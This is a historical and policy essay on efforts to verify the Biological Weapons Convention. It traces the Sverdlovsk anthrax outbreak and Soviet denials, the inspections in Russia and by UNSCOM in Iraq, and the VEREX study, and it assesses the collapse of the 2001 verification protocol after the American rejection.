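In April and May 1979, people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg, fell ill with anthrax. At least 68 died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, which was plausible because anthrax occurs naturally in livestock and can spread to people. US agencies believed the victims had inhaled spores that escaped by accident from a military laboratory in the city.

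Scientists could distinguish between these explanations if they knew where the victims had been. Bad meat would have caused illness wherever people bought or ate it, while a cloud of spores would have affected people downwind of its source. But the Soviet government controlled access to the city, the patients and the records, and it could have vetoed any Security Council investigation.

Matthew Meselson, the Harvard biologist who had urged Kissinger to give up toxins, spent years trying to learn more about the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak. In June 1986 he asked Martin Kaplan to renew a request for Meselson to visit the Soviet Union. Kaplan headed the Pugwash Conferences, international meetings of scientists on arms control. *Discussions in Moscow Regarding Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak* (Meselson, 1986) records the talks that followed. Soviet officials gradually released more information, and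 in 1988 Meselson called their account plausible and consistent with what was known about earlier outbreaks.

That year other scientists were also more critical of Washington than of Moscow. An editorial printed with Meselson's *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* accused those responsible for American claims of failing to confront contrary evidence. It also called on both countries to open their recently declared defence laboratories to each other's scientists.

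The critics were right to ask for better evidence, but they gave too much weight to the consistency of the Soviet account. Meselson could compare the account with earlier outbreaks, but its details came from officials who had a motive to mislead him and knew what an outbreak from infected meat should look like.

In 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson went to the city with a team that included his wife, the sociologist Jeanne Guillemin. They interviewed victims' families, and according to Infection Control Today they also talked to local doctors and visited cemeteries. From this they worked out where the victims had lived and worked, and compared the pattern with weather records from 1979.

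Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) found in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone running from the military facility to the southern edge of the city. The zone ran parallel to a northerly wind that had blown shortly before the outbreak, and livestock had died of anthrax farther south along the same line. According to Zilinskas, the spores reached six villages. Meselson's team concluded that anthrax had escaped into the air from the military facility and caused the deaths.

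The livestock deaths made the case particularly strong. Infected meat could conceivably have reached one district of a city through a single shop or canteen, but it would not also have killed animals in villages on a line drawn from an army base through that district. Meselson, who had once found the infected-meat account plausible, had now disproved it.

But the map alone could not show that the Soviet Union had broken the Convention, because an accident in a lawful vaccine laboratory could also have killed people downwind. After the 1992 visit, the team still could not say what the staff had been doing when the spores escaped, or why nobody under 21 was among the dead. Investigators needed people from inside the programme to tell them that the facility was a weapons factory. According to Zilinskas, the military soon closed the plant and moved production to Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, so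 the accident did not stop the programme.

### The defectors and Yeltsin's admission

Pasechnik, who directed one of the programme's major research institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Zilinskas dates the defection to March and Leitenberg to late October. Until then Western governments knew of institutes and suspicious events but had little reliable information about how they were connected. Pasechnik could tell British and American officials from his own experience that a supposedly civilian organisation was working on weapons.

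In March 1990 the American and British governments formally asked the Soviet Union to end the programme. Between May 1990 and July 1991 President Bush, Prime Minister Thatcher and their officials raised it as many as fifteen times with Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, and his foreign minister. Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed.

Soviet documents show that Gorbachev knew about the programme. According to Leitenberg, the Politburo was discussing it by November 1986 under the name "Special Problems". Officials proposed to destroy the stocks but keep everything else, and they apparently did not begin destroying the stocks until late 1989. In 2010 the National Security Archive, a research centre in Washington, posted translations of internal papers. According to History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010), these papers show leaders debating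 the cover-up amid Western protests.

Leitenberg adds that military officials lied to Gorbachev and the Politburo as well, and that Gorbachev was losing control of the country at the time. This may help explain why he did not close the programme, but it does not excuse the denials, since he knew enough to realise they were false.

Alibek defected to the United States in 1992. He had helped to run all of Biopreparat, whereas Pasechnik had run one institute, so he could describe how its parts worked together. He also confirmed that the programme had not ended with the Soviet Union. His memoir is most reliable on the institutes he supervised. It deserves more caution on military plans, because the General Staff did not share them with Biopreparat's managers.

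Boris Yeltsin, who became leader of an independent Russia at the end of 1991, had been the top Communist official in the Sverdlovsk region during the outbreak. In 1992, under American pressure, he publicly acknowledged that an offensive programme had existed and had continued until March of that year. In May he told a newspaper that the KGB had admitted that military work caused the outbreak. These statements were stronger evidence than a defector's account, because the leader of the state that had taken over the Soviet Union's treaty obligations was confirming that the Soviet Union had breached them.

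Yeltsin ordered an end to the programme and promised to dismiss the officers who had run it, but according to Leitenberg he left them in their posts. After further defections, Britain and the United States said that the work was still going on in September 1992. That month Russia agreed to allow visits to its military biological sites. Under Vladimir Putin, the Russian government withdrew the admission and again claimed that the Soviet programme had been purely defensive.

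### What outsiders learned, and when

Satellites were the only main source of intelligence that did not depend on an accident or a defection. They could photograph new buildings, fences and a remote test site, but not the cultures inside a laboratory or the orders its director had received. Biopreparat's commercial cover made the pictures harder to interpret. The Federation of American Scientists describes American intelligence on the programme as thin before 1972, meagre and often of doubtful value in the 1970s, and only slightly better in the 1980s.

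| Source of evidence | What it revealed | When |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Suspicious sites, but not their purpose | Throughout, without settling the question |
| Anthrax outbreak | A probable release from a military site | 1979, with scientific confirmation in 1994 |
| Pasechnik | Weapons work inside Biopreparat | 1989, fourteen years after the treaty took effect |
| Alibek | How Biopreparat worked as a whole, and that the work had continued | 1992 |
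| Yeltsin | Official confirmation of an offensive programme | 1992 |
| Politburo and Central Committee papers | What Gorbachev and other leaders knew | Obtained by researchers in 2006; translations online in 2010 |

The outbreak came only four years after the Convention took effect, and it gave foreign governments a specific place to ask about. But the Convention gave investigators no right to visit Compound 19 or speak to doctors in the city. With that right, they might have tested the contaminated-meat explanation while patients were still alive and records were fresh. Instead, they did not get evidence from the victims' families until thirteen years after the outbreak.

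## Inspections in Russia and Iraq in the 1990s

### The first visits to Biopreparat

Foreign inspectors first entered the suspected Soviet sites in January 1991, nearly twelve years after the Sverdlovsk outbreak. Gorbachev, who was still denying that a weapons programme existed, had invited American and British teams to visit institutes belonging to Biopreparat, the programme's civilian branch. The main public account is *The Trilateral Agreement* (Kelly, 2002), by David Kelly, a British microbiologist who took part in inspections in both Russia and Iraq. The teams' reports were still classified, so readers could not check his account against them.

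The governments first negotiated at length over team size, access, recording and even vaccinations, which gave the Soviet side time to clean up the sites and prepare cover stories. The visitors chose four institutes that Vladimir Pasechnik, who had defected in 1989, had known well. At Obolensk, their hosts kept them out of the plague laboratories and some of the test chambers, citing quarantine rules that Kelly considered spurious. At Pasechnik's old institute in Leningrad, officials said the milling machines were for grinding salt.

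The most serious incident was at Koltsovo, where technical staff admitted they were studying smallpox. Senior officials contradicted them but could not explain why the institute had the virus. The visitors learned more from that disagreement than they could have from the equipment, which might have had several uses.

A Soviet team made a return visit to four American sites in December 1991. At Pine Bluff it saw derelict weapons-filling lines and dilapidated storage bunkers from the programme Nixon had ended, and claimed they showed that the United States had kept a mothballed capability.

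### The 1992 statement

Yeltsin's admissions in 1992 left open whether the work had stopped. That August, after receiving more information from a defector, the British and American governments complained formally to Russia. Officials from the three countries met in Moscow on 10 and 11 September and agreed on a joint statement, reproduced in the US State Department's *US, UK, Russia to Extend Cooperation in BW Control* (1992).

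Russia said it had ended offensive research, closed its testing site and halved the staff of its military biological programmes. It agreed to visits to any non-military biological site at any time. Visitors would have "unrestricted access" and could take samples, conduct interviews and make recordings, provided they protected commercial secrets. Comparable visits to American and British sites would follow.

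Russia did not agree to open its military sites on the same terms as its civilian ones. The three governments left visits to the military sites to a working group, which was to consider them "on a reciprocal basis". The visitors could start with the civilian institutes, but they needed another agreement to reach the military ones, and they never got it. Kelly placed Biopreparat, the civilian network, at the periphery of the weapons programme.

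Yeltsin also ordered an inquiry into the Leningrad institute, in what was by then St Petersburg, and invited foreign observers. When the inquiry met in November 1992, the American and British observers asked the questions while the Russian academics who were supposed to investigate watched. The academics concluded that nothing improper was going on, but the observers thought the inquiry superficial and were frustrated to see work continuing.

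American and British teams visited Pokrov and Berdsk in October 1993, and Omutninsk and Obolensk in January 1994. The plants at Berdsk and Omutninsk shared their grounds with other organisations of concern. Russia insisted on a legal definition of a site, so visitors who wanted to enter a neighbouring organisation's building had to give up a visit elsewhere.

Even with these limits, the teams found large production plants in hardened buildings, test chambers and space for weapons-filling lines at Pokrov, Berdsk and Omutninsk. Kelly considered these findings evidence of Soviet violations after 1975, although they included no "smoking gun". The teams also relied heavily on what defectors had told them. Ken Alibek, who took part in the 1991 visits on the Soviet side, later confirmed that the hosts had deceived the visiting teams.

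### Why the Russian visits stopped

The Russians made their next return visits in February and March 1994. They asked to see two Pfizer sites, including the Army's former weapons plant in Indiana, which contained only remnants from the 1940s. Pfizer was so worried about its trade secrets that it let the visitors in only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened personally.

In Liverpool, the Russians visited Evans Medical, which they suspected of making anthrax. The company had in fact packaged anthrax vaccine for British troops during the 1990–91 Gulf War. With help from government advisers, it gave the Russians the access they requested and, according to Kelly, showed that it had never done prohibited work.

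Gorbachev's original invitation had not required return visits, but Soviet negotiators were asking for them by late 1990. Kelly thought reciprocity drew attention away from Russia and let it make counter-accusations. He conceded that it kept the process going and probably made it easier to persuade the directors of secret institutes to admit foreigners. Some Russian suspicion may have been sincere, after years of KGB briefings about American cheating.

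In 1994 American, British and Russian negotiators met in London and Moscow to discuss access to military sites and rules for future visits. The proposed rules limited a visit to two days, defined sites narrowly and required both sides to agree on the visit's objectives. The Americans and British presented confidential accounts of their former programmes in London, but Russia offered nothing comparable there. Its presentation in Moscow that October fell well short of what the other two governments expected. The three governments also failed to agree on access to relevant sites in other countries, including the former Soviet republics.

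Kelly mainly blamed Russia's refusal to open its military sites and give a full account of its programme. But he also described a collective lack of resolve, as Western governments had other business with Yeltsin that looked more likely to succeed. The exchanges ended with a letter from the Russian foreign minister to the American secretary of state in April 1996, which the Americans never answered.

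### The UN commission's powers in Iraq

Iraq had much less freedom to refuse. In April 1991, after an American-led coalition had driven its army out of Kuwait, the UN Security Council passed resolution 687, which required Iraq to give up its biological and chemical weapons and longer-range missiles. The resolution also created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to see that Iraq complied.

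According to the digest of UN documents in the Federation of American Scientists' *UNSCOM and the Iraqi Biological Weapons Program*, Iraq had 15 days to declare what it held. It had to admit inspectors to the declared sites and any others the commission named, and hand over prohibited items for destruction. The commission had helicopters and an American U-2 aircraft for photography. The UN Security Council kept sanctions and an oil embargo in force while the work went on. Iraq had to disclose everything, and the commission did not have to prove that weapons remained.

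These powers came from the Security Council, not from the Convention. Iraq signed the Convention in 1972 but ratified it only in 1991, after the war. When it built its arsenal, it was therefore a signatory, expected under international law not to defeat the treaty's purpose but not yet bound by Article I.

### Why the early inspections found no proof

For four years Iraq said it had done only a little defensive research, with ten people at one site. Inspectors first visited Al Hakam, which later proved to be the main production plant, in August 1991. Richard Butler, who chaired the commission from 1997, recalled in *Aziz-Butler 3 August Talks* that from that first visit until the summer of 1995, Iraq denied the plant had any connection with biological weapons.

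The inspectors had access to Al Hakam but misread what they saw. According to the chronology CBW Events, a report concluded that the plant could not make biological weapons because it lacked proper containment, the barriers that stop organisms from escaping. The inspectors had apparently assumed that a weapons factory would protect its staff and neighbours. The report also cleared a foot-and-mouth vaccine plant at Daura and claimed that the commission knew everything about Iraq's biological activities. Iraq later admitted to producing biological agents at both plants.

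There were also few weapons left to find. Iraq later claimed to have secretly destroyed its biological munitions and remaining agent in mid-1991, although the resolution required international supervision. By the time inspectors knew which sites mattered, they were examining equipment with civilian uses and interviewing staff who had orders to hide the programme.

### The growth-medium calculation

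In autumn 1994 the commission reviewed everything it had collected and tried to draw up a material balance, which compares the amount of a material a country acquired with the amounts it can show it used, destroyed or still has. One of the materials was growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria. Hospitals use it to identify infections, so owning some was not a sign of wrongdoing.

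Iraq admitted that a government import office had bought nearly 39,000 kilograms of growth medium in 1988, supposedly for hospitals. In April 1995, UNSCOM (1995) reported to the Security Council that, by Iraq's own figures, its hospitals together used less than 200 kilograms a year. At that rate the purchase would have lasted about 195 years, but the manufacturer guaranteed the medium for only four or five.

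The inspectors found about 22,000 kilograms still in storage. The table compares the rest with the most that hospitals could have used between 1988 and 1994. This maximum is generous because the health ministry was also buying its own supplies.

| Step in the calculation | Kilograms |
|---|---|
| Imported in 1988 | about 39,000 |
| Minus the amount still in storage | about 22,000 |
| Missing | about 17,000 |
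| Minus seven years of hospital use at 200 kilograms a year | 1,400 |
| Still unexplained | about 15,600 |

Iraq called the size of the order a one-off mistake. It said it had sent the missing medium to provincial hospitals, where rioters destroyed all of it and the records after the war. Yet by its account it had sent none to regions without riots, and it had not resupplied the hospitals although it had tonnes in storage. The medium had also come in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms. Diagnostic laboratories normally buy packages of a kilogram or less, because the contents spoil soon after opening. When the commission asked for delivery papers, Iraq produced a set and later admitted that officials had "recreated" them.

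The calculation showed that Iraq's account was false, but it did not prove what had happened to the missing medium. To find out, the commission interviewed more than 50 Iraqis and examined equipment purchases that Iraq could not convincingly explain. A foreign supplier also confirmed that Iraq had tried to order anthrax strains suited to weapons, although Iraq denied this. The commission concluded that Al Hakam was a weapons plant and confronted Iraq in February 1995.

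The Iraqi leadership took the challenge seriously. On 5 February Saddam Hussein and his security council discussed how the commission's chairman, Rolf Ekeus, might interpret the biological file, according to the archive summary of the Wilson Center's *Meeting between Saddam Hussein and His Security Council* (1995). In public, Iraq still denied everything.

### What Iraq admitted, and when

On 1 July 1995 Iraq acknowledged for the first time that it had run an offensive programme and had produced large quantities of two agents at Al Hakam, but it denied putting them into weapons. It repeated this version in a written declaration on 4 August. The commission suspected that Iraq had adjusted the production figures to account for the missing growth medium.

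Three days later General Hussein Kamel, who had overseen Iraq's weapons programmes, left Baghdad for Jordan. The government said that he had hidden information from its own leaders. On 17 August it withdrew the declaration and admitted that it had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents. UNSCOM's *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) gives the quantities that Iraq then declared:

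| Agent | Produced (litres) | Put into munitions (litres) | Bombs | Missile warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botulinum toxin | At least 19,000 | Nearly 10,000 | 100 | 13 |
| Anthrax | 8,500 | About 6,500 | 50 | 10 |
| Aflatoxin, a fungal toxin | 2,200 | 1,580 | 16 | 2 |

On 20 August Iraqi officials led inspectors to a farm that supposedly belonged to Kamel's family. The IAEA, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, described more than a hundred metal trunks and boxes of documents and metals there. Ekeus then questioned Kamel in Jordan for about three hours, according to the UN notes of the conversation.

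The commission had reported its suspicions about the programme four months before Kamel defected, and Iraq had admitted producing agents five weeks before he left, though writers sometimes credit his defection with exposing the programme. The defection did lead Iraq to admit that it had built and deployed the weapons, and it gave the inspectors documents they had not found in four years.

The growth-medium evidence made Iraq's denials hard to sustain, but sanctions also affected when it abandoned them. In June UNSCOM (1995) reported that the deputy prime minister had said Iraq was cooperating only to get the sanctions and embargo lifted. Iraq had offered to address the biological issue if the commission gave it reason to expect they would be.

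### The limits of the Iraqi inspections

The inspectors destroyed the whole of Al Hakam and, according to the Project on Defense Alternatives, 17,750 kilograms of growth medium. Meanwhile, they monitored civilian biology across Iraq. By October 1995 their list had 79 sites, including 35 research centres and universities and 13 breweries, distilleries and dairies. They tagged equipment, made surprise visits and installed 22 cameras at three of the sites.

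Even so, the inspectors could not confirm that Iraq had declared everything. *The Nature and Amounts of Iraq's Stored BW Material Remain Unresolved*, part of a 2004 US Senate report, quotes an estimate that Iraq could have made two to four times as much anthrax and botulinum toxin as it declared. International experts who met in Baghdad in July 1998 concluded that the declaration as a whole could not be verified. In its reports of January 1999, which two governments circulated as *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives* (1999), the commission wrote that it could not present a biological material balance because it did not know how much Iraq had produced and had no firm figures for what remained, much of which Iraq had secretly destroyed.

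In August 1998 Iraq demanded that the commission either show that it still had prohibited items or declare that it had disarmed. The commission refused, reasoning that Iraq controlled the most important information and would gain from hiding it. This was a sensible rule for inspections, but under it a country that had destroyed both its weapons and its records might never be able to clear itself. After the 2003 invasion, American-led search teams found no stockpile of biological weapons. Iraq's accounts did have gaps, but the governments that took them as evidence of hidden weapons were wrong.

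### What a voluntary treaty could use

| | Russia | Iraq |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Selected civilian sites; no military sites | Any site the commission named, though Iraq obstructed its work |
| Duration | A few short visits, 1991–1994 | Inspections from 1991 to 1998, with resident monitors in the later years |
| Documents | Visitors could not examine them properly | A right to see records; Iraq withheld and forged some |
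| Interviews | Stilted, with officials contradicting staff | More than 50 people in the main investigation |
| Coercion | Diplomatic pressure | Sanctions and an oil embargo after a lost war |

Governments that agree to inspections could use the material-balance method without the commission's powers. Laboratories and factories would have to declare what they buy and use, and exporters would have to be willing to share their sales records. The method also suits Article I of the Convention, which prohibits biological agents and toxins in quantities that have no peaceful justification.

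The missing growth medium in Iraq was unusually easy to detect because the country's biotechnology industry was small. If a country with a large vaccine industry used 2,000 tonnes of growth medium a year, the 17 tonnes missing in Iraq would be less than one per cent of that, and ordinary bookkeeping errors might hide them. The Soviet Union had a large industry of this kind, so a similar calculation would probably have revealed much less there. Import records also omit any growth medium a country makes itself.

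Interviews need no special technology, and they were useful in both countries. Kelly also recommended that governments give a complete account of their past programmes, in confidence if necessary, so that inspectors can compare it with what they see. Agreeing on a site's boundaries in advance would prevent disputes like those at Berdsk and Omutninsk.

Managed access is the hardest procedure to transfer. It lets a host protect unrelated secrets, but the host must answer the inspectors' concerns in some other way. Evans Medical showed that an innocent company can do this successfully. Russian officials used restrictions on access to keep visitors away from evidence. Inspectors who are refused access may become more suspicious, but they cannot tell from the refusal alone whether the host is protecting a weapon or a trade secret. Even innocent hosts may object, as Pfizer did. Kelly thought the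 drug industry's anger over the 1994 visits contributed to the American rejection of the draft protocol in 2001.

States are unlikely to agree to years of unrestricted inspections backed by an embargo. Kelly saw little prospect of even a remotely similar arrangement for Russia. He doubted that any existing procedure could determine whether Russia had permanently given up biological weapons unless its government first fully disclosed its past and current work.

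## The failed attempt to add verification, 1991–2001

### The experts' 21 measures

In September 1991, eight months after British and American visitors first entered Biopreparat's institutes, the Convention's members held their Third Review Conference. They asked a group of government experts whether any kind of checking was technically possible, but did not commit themselves to inspections. The group, known as VEREX (verification experts), met four times in Geneva between March 1992 and September 1993 under Tibor Tóth, a Hungarian diplomat.

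The experts had to look for measures that could determine whether a country was breaking either paragraph of Article I, by holding agents without a peaceful justification or weapons to deliver them. VEREX's *Report* (1993) judges each measure by six criteria. Three concern effectiveness: how much the measure reveals, whether it can distinguish prohibited from permitted work, and whether it can resolve doubts about compliance. The other three concern the burden: the staff and equipment needed, the financial, legal and safety implications, and the effect on research, industry and trade secrets.

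| Where the checking happens | Measures |
|---|---|
| Away from the site (12) | Monitoring of publications; monitoring of laws; data on transfers and production; voluntary sharing of information; scientific exchange visits; declarations; surveillance by satellite, by aircraft and from the ground; sampling outside the fence; observation from outside; auditing of records elsewhere |
| On the site (9) | Exchange visits under international arrangements; interviews; visual inspection; identification of key equipment; auditing; sampling; medical examination; continuous monitoring by instruments; continuous monitoring by resident staff |

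The experts expected little from satellites, because biological work has few distinctive signs visible from above. Aircraft might do better over an open-air testing ground. Samples taken outside a site's fence would probably miss anything relevant, and even a positive result might not show where the organism came from. Declarations needed little equipment and gave a baseline for the other measures, but no government was likely to declare a prohibited activity. They would be most useful when other evidence revealed an undeclared site, since the government would then have to explain the omission.

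VEREX also examined five combinations of measures, such as declarations together with shared information, satellite pictures and visual inspection, to see whether measures achieved more together than the sum of what each achieved alone. Some did, for example because a declaration could help inspectors decide where to go and what to ask. But the measures' weaknesses also added up, and some combinations made them worse. The experts stressed that the five combinations were illustrations, not proposals for a verification system.

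The experts concluded that no single measure could reliably separate prohibited from permitted work, but that some of the measures would strengthen the Convention. This was more hopeful than the British paper of 1968, which had ruled out verification altogether, but it fell well short of concluding that governments could verify the treaty. The experts had not agreed on lists of agents or threshold quantities, and they admitted that they could not accurately assess how well all 21 measures would work. Both sides of the later dispute could therefore fairly quote the report in their support.

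### Why most alarms could be false

An example with invented numbers shows why a single measure can mislead even when it is fairly accurate. Suppose there are 5,000 dual-use sites in the world, and 5 of them are doing illicit work. A visit catches 80 per cent of illicit sites and wrongly flags 2 per cent of lawful ones. If inspectors visit every site once, they get these results:

| | Illicit sites | Lawful sites |
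|---|---|---|
| Total | 5 | 4,995 |
| Flagged as suspicious | 4 | about 100 |
| Not flagged | 1 | about 4,895 |

The inspectors flag about 104 sites, of which only 4, or less than 4 per cent, are illicit. The visits are informative, since an illicit site is 40 times as likely as a lawful one to be flagged. But lawful sites outnumber illicit ones by 999 to 1, so even a small error rate produces far more false alarms than correct detections.

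Now suppose that a defector's account and some purchase records point to 50 sites, of which 4 are illicit. With the same error rates, visits to those 50 would flag on average 3.2 illicit sites and 0.9 lawful ones, so about 78 per cent of the flagged sites would be illicit. The improvement comes from a better list rather than more skilful inspectors, who would still miss the fifth illicit site because it is not on the list. At these error rates, a flagged site is more likely to be illicit than lawful only if more than one in 41 of the listed sites is illicit.

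A second visit to each flagged site would also help, but only if the two teams' mistakes were independent, and often they would not be. If a secure vaccine plant's layout makes one team suspicious, it will probably make the next team suspicious too.

Nobody knew the real error rates in the 1990s, and they would have depended on how much access inspectors had. The arithmetic is a strong argument against treating a suspicious finding from a visit as proof of a violation, but a weaker argument against visits themselves, because inspectors can investigate the finding further. In Iraq, UNSCOM found a discrepancy in growth medium and then built its case through interviews and information from foreign suppliers.

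### From technical study to negotiation

In September 1994 the members held a special conference to consider the VEREX report. The *Non-Paper of the Chairman of the Committee of the Whole* (BWC Special Conference, 1994) noted that governments could now add political considerations to the technical findings. The members set up a new Ad Hoc Group, open to all of them, to draft proposals for a legally binding instrument. Its mandate, reprinted in Dando and Whitby (2025), covered "possible verification measures", which had to be reliable and cost-effective but as non-intrusive as possible.

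The United States supported this plan. According to Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, the American official Donald Mahley told the special conference that the measures should be mandatory and should include visits to facilities. In a working paper, the United States asked for on-site measures at short notice and listed commercial, academic and government sites as places that could legitimately be investigated. In 1996 President Clinton told the UN General Assembly that negotiators should finish by 1998.

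The talks began in 1995, and from 1997 delegates worked on a "rolling text" with brackets around the many passages they disputed. On 30 March 2001 Tóth, who also chaired this group, proposed a 210-page compromise to try to break the deadlock. Reactions were mixed, but Rissanen (2001), in *Hurdles Cleared, Obstacles Remaining*, wrote that the next session ended in May with applause and some sense of accomplishment.

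### What the draft protocol contained

Tóth's text would have created an Organization for the Prohibition of Biological Weapons with a staff of about 250. A conference of all members would have set policy, and an Executive Council of 51 elected members would have decided on disputed visits and investigations. Brugger's *Executive Summary of the Chairman's Text* describes a system in which scrutiny increased by stages.

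The draft protocol would first have required each government to declare whether it had held biological weapons at any time since 1946, and to describe its defence programmes of the previous ten years. Every April, each government would also have had to list its highest-containment laboratories and certain other sites, such as vaccine plants above a given size, and summarise its current defence work. Smaller defence sites would have been exempt. A government that failed to report could have lost its vote or its right to sit on the Council.

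The organisation's staff could then have made up to 120 visits a year worldwide. Between half and three-quarters of these would have been "transparency visits" to declared sites, chosen at random. No country could have received more than seven in a year, but every country that declared sites would have received at least two in five years. The host would have had fourteen days' notice, the team would have had no more than four people, and only the host could have operated the cameras. Plants that produced drugs and antibiotics would have been exempt for about the first five years.

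If a declaration looked wrong or incomplete, another government could have asked for clarification, including about a site that should have been declared. It would have asked first by letter and then at a meeting. If neither resolved the matter and the country being questioned did not offer a visit within 21 days, the Council could have voted to impose one.

A government that suspected a violation could have requested an investigation. A facility investigation would have started with as little as 12 hours' notice, involved up to 25 people and lasted up to 84 hours. A field investigation, into an alleged attack or a suspicious outbreak, could have lasted 30 days. The Council's voting rules depended on how intrusive the request was and whose territory it concerned.

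| Requested investigation | Council's decision |
|---|---|
| A suspect facility | Goes ahead only if a simple majority votes for it |
| An alleged attack on the requesting country's territory | Goes ahead unless three-quarters vote to stop it |
| An alleged attack on another country's territory | Goes ahead unless a simple majority votes to stop it |
| An outbreak on the requesting country's territory | Goes ahead unless two-thirds vote to stop it |
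| An outbreak on another country's territory | Goes ahead only if a simple majority votes for it |

No country had a veto, which was the greatest improvement on Article VI. If these rules had applied in 1979, the United States could have asked for an investigation of the anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk. A majority of the Council would have had to approve the request, because the outbreak was on another country's territory, but the Soviet Union could not have blocked it alone. If the vote had passed, foreign doctors might have reached the city while patients were still in hospital.

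The Soviet authorities would still have controlled much of what the doctors saw. The host would have negotiated access with the investigators but made the final decision, and in a facility investigation it could have refused to allow samples. A host that restricted access was expected to make every reasonable effort to address the concern in another way. Russian officials had abused this arrangement, known as managed access, during the visits of the early 1990s. A government with something to hide could not have kept investigators out of the country, but it could probably have kept them out of the room containing the evidence, if it was willing to accept the resulting suspicion.

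### The comparison with chemical inspections

The negotiators borrowed much of this design from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has its own inspectorate in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Mahley later called the model seriously flawed. He argued that relatively few plants make the ingredients of chemical weapons, and that these plants need recognisable equipment because the ingredients are so toxic and corrosive. The OPCW can list such plants and visit them regularly, and an unlisted plant looks suspicious for that reason alone. But almost any sizeable biological laboratory could be diverted to weapons work.

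Pearson and colleagues replied that chemical declarations are selective too. A plant does not have to report a listed chemical if it makes less than a set amount, or if it could make the chemical but does not. Even so, by 1998 governments had declared 24 inspectable sites for the most dangerous listed chemicals, 448 for the other two lists and 3,314 for other organic chemicals. The chemical inspectorate works with a chosen sample of the relevant industry, as the biological one would have.

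This reply refutes the claim that chemical declarations are universal, but it is a weaker answer to the underlying point about biology. Inspectors can check chemical stocks by weighing tonnes of material and looking for what is missing, but a laboratory can destroy a culture and grow it again from a vial.

The chemical treaty is also stronger because its inspections are harder to block. A member can request a challenge inspection at any site in another member's territory, and the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's council vote to stop it. Under Tóth's text, a facility investigation needed a majority in favour.

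Even that stronger system has failed to prevent violations. Syria joined the chemical treaty in 2013, and international teams supervised the removal and destruction of the roughly 1,300 tonnes of chemicals it had declared. In April 2017 the nerve agent sarin killed dozens of people in the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun, and a joint investigation by the United Nations and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible. In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its entire declared stockpile. Six months later somebody used a nerve agent of a type developed in the Soviet Union against a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury, and Britain blamed the Russian state.

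In both countries the inspectors had checked what the government declared, but the problem was what it had presumably left out. Challenge inspections exist for such cases, but no member asked for one in the treaty's first 25 years. A right to investigate helps only if some government is willing to make the accusation and accept the political consequences. Still, the inspectors removed a large arsenal from Syria during a civil war, and the OPCW's laboratories could identify the agents used afterwards. These results suggest that the draft protocol might have made cheating harder and investigation quicker, but nobody could reasonably have promised that it would prevent violations.

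### The American refusal

The Ad Hoc Group's last scheduled session before the next Review Conference opened on 23 July 2001. Over two days, speakers for more than 50 of the roughly 55 participating states backed Tóth's text as the basis for a final decision. On 25 July Mahley, now special negotiator for the George W. Bush administration, rejected it.

Mahley told the delegates that the draft would not improve the ability to verify compliance and would put national security and confidential business information at risk (*Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, 2001). The United States had looked for changes that would make the text acceptable and concluded that "no modification" would. Rissanen pointed out that the United States had rejected both the draft and further work on any such agreement (*United States Rejects Protocol*, 2001). The talks then collapsed (Whitehair and Brugger,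 *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*).

Mahley insisted that his delegation had raised these objections since 1995. Pearson and colleagues found little sign of this in the written record. The United States had submitted about 16 of more than 450 working papers, and its papers dealt with the details of visits, declarations and investigations without questioning the whole approach. In 1998 it had joined 28 other countries in a paper calling for declarations, visits, investigations and a permanent organisation. A delegation can also object aloud or in private, so the written record does not disprove Mahley's claim. But the 1998 paper shows that the United States had publicly supported the basic structure it now called unworkable.

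American opinion was also divided. Mahley (2001), in *The Biological Weapons Convention*, gave the administration's view of the talks at a House of Representatives hearing on 10 July. At the same hearing, the former disarmament ambassador James Leonard argued that completing the protocol would improve American security despite its clear imperfections. Dando and Whitby, looking back more than twenty years later, point to the subject's low priority in Washington.

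### Would the protocol have caught violators?

Mahley's most serious argument was that the United States alone had thousands, and perhaps tens of thousands, of sites that could be relevant to the Convention. Governments would declare only some such sites, almost at random, and the staff would visit a random few of those. Most visits would go to the countries with the largest biological industries, which were not the most likely violators. A State Department spokesman added that the text offered "nothing new to our verification capabilities" (U.S. State Department, 2001).

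The draft's rules partly support him. A country's chance of a visit would have risen with the number of sites it declared, so a suspect country with one declared laboratory might have received two visits in five years, each with two weeks' notice. In the invented example above, 90 random visits a year across all 5,000 sites would catch an illicit site about once every fourteen years and raise nearly two false alarms a year.

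Pearson, Dando and Sims answered that the negotiators had intended to list only the most important sites, not every relevant one. Trial surveys had suggested 30 to 50 such sites in Canada, 40 in Italy and 50 in the five Nordic countries together. If governments declared only 500 sites, including all 5 illicit ones, the same 90 visits would catch about seven in ten years.

Random visits could therefore have reached a violation only if the violator had declared the site. The Soviet Union hid much of its programme inside institutes with a real civilian purpose, and it might well have declared some of them to appear compliant. A government that used a small unmarked building would not have declared it. Only the clarification and investigation procedures could have helped then, and they required somebody to suspect a violation first.

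The American case was weakest here. The United States had the best intelligence in the world, so it stood to gain more than most countries from a legal way to follow up a tip. After Pasechnik defected in 1989, it had names and places, but it spent more than a year persuading Gorbachev to admit visitors. Under the draft, it could have requested a facility investigation and sought the votes to approve it. The outcome would have been uncertain, but the Soviet Union could not have blocked the investigation with a veto.

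Mahley also went too far in claiming that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not yield useful information. Visitors to Koltsovo had learned about smallpox research from a disagreement between their hosts, and UNSCOM had exposed Al Hakam. Both discoveries relied on access combined with interviews, defectors or trade records, which is what VEREX had meant by combining measures.

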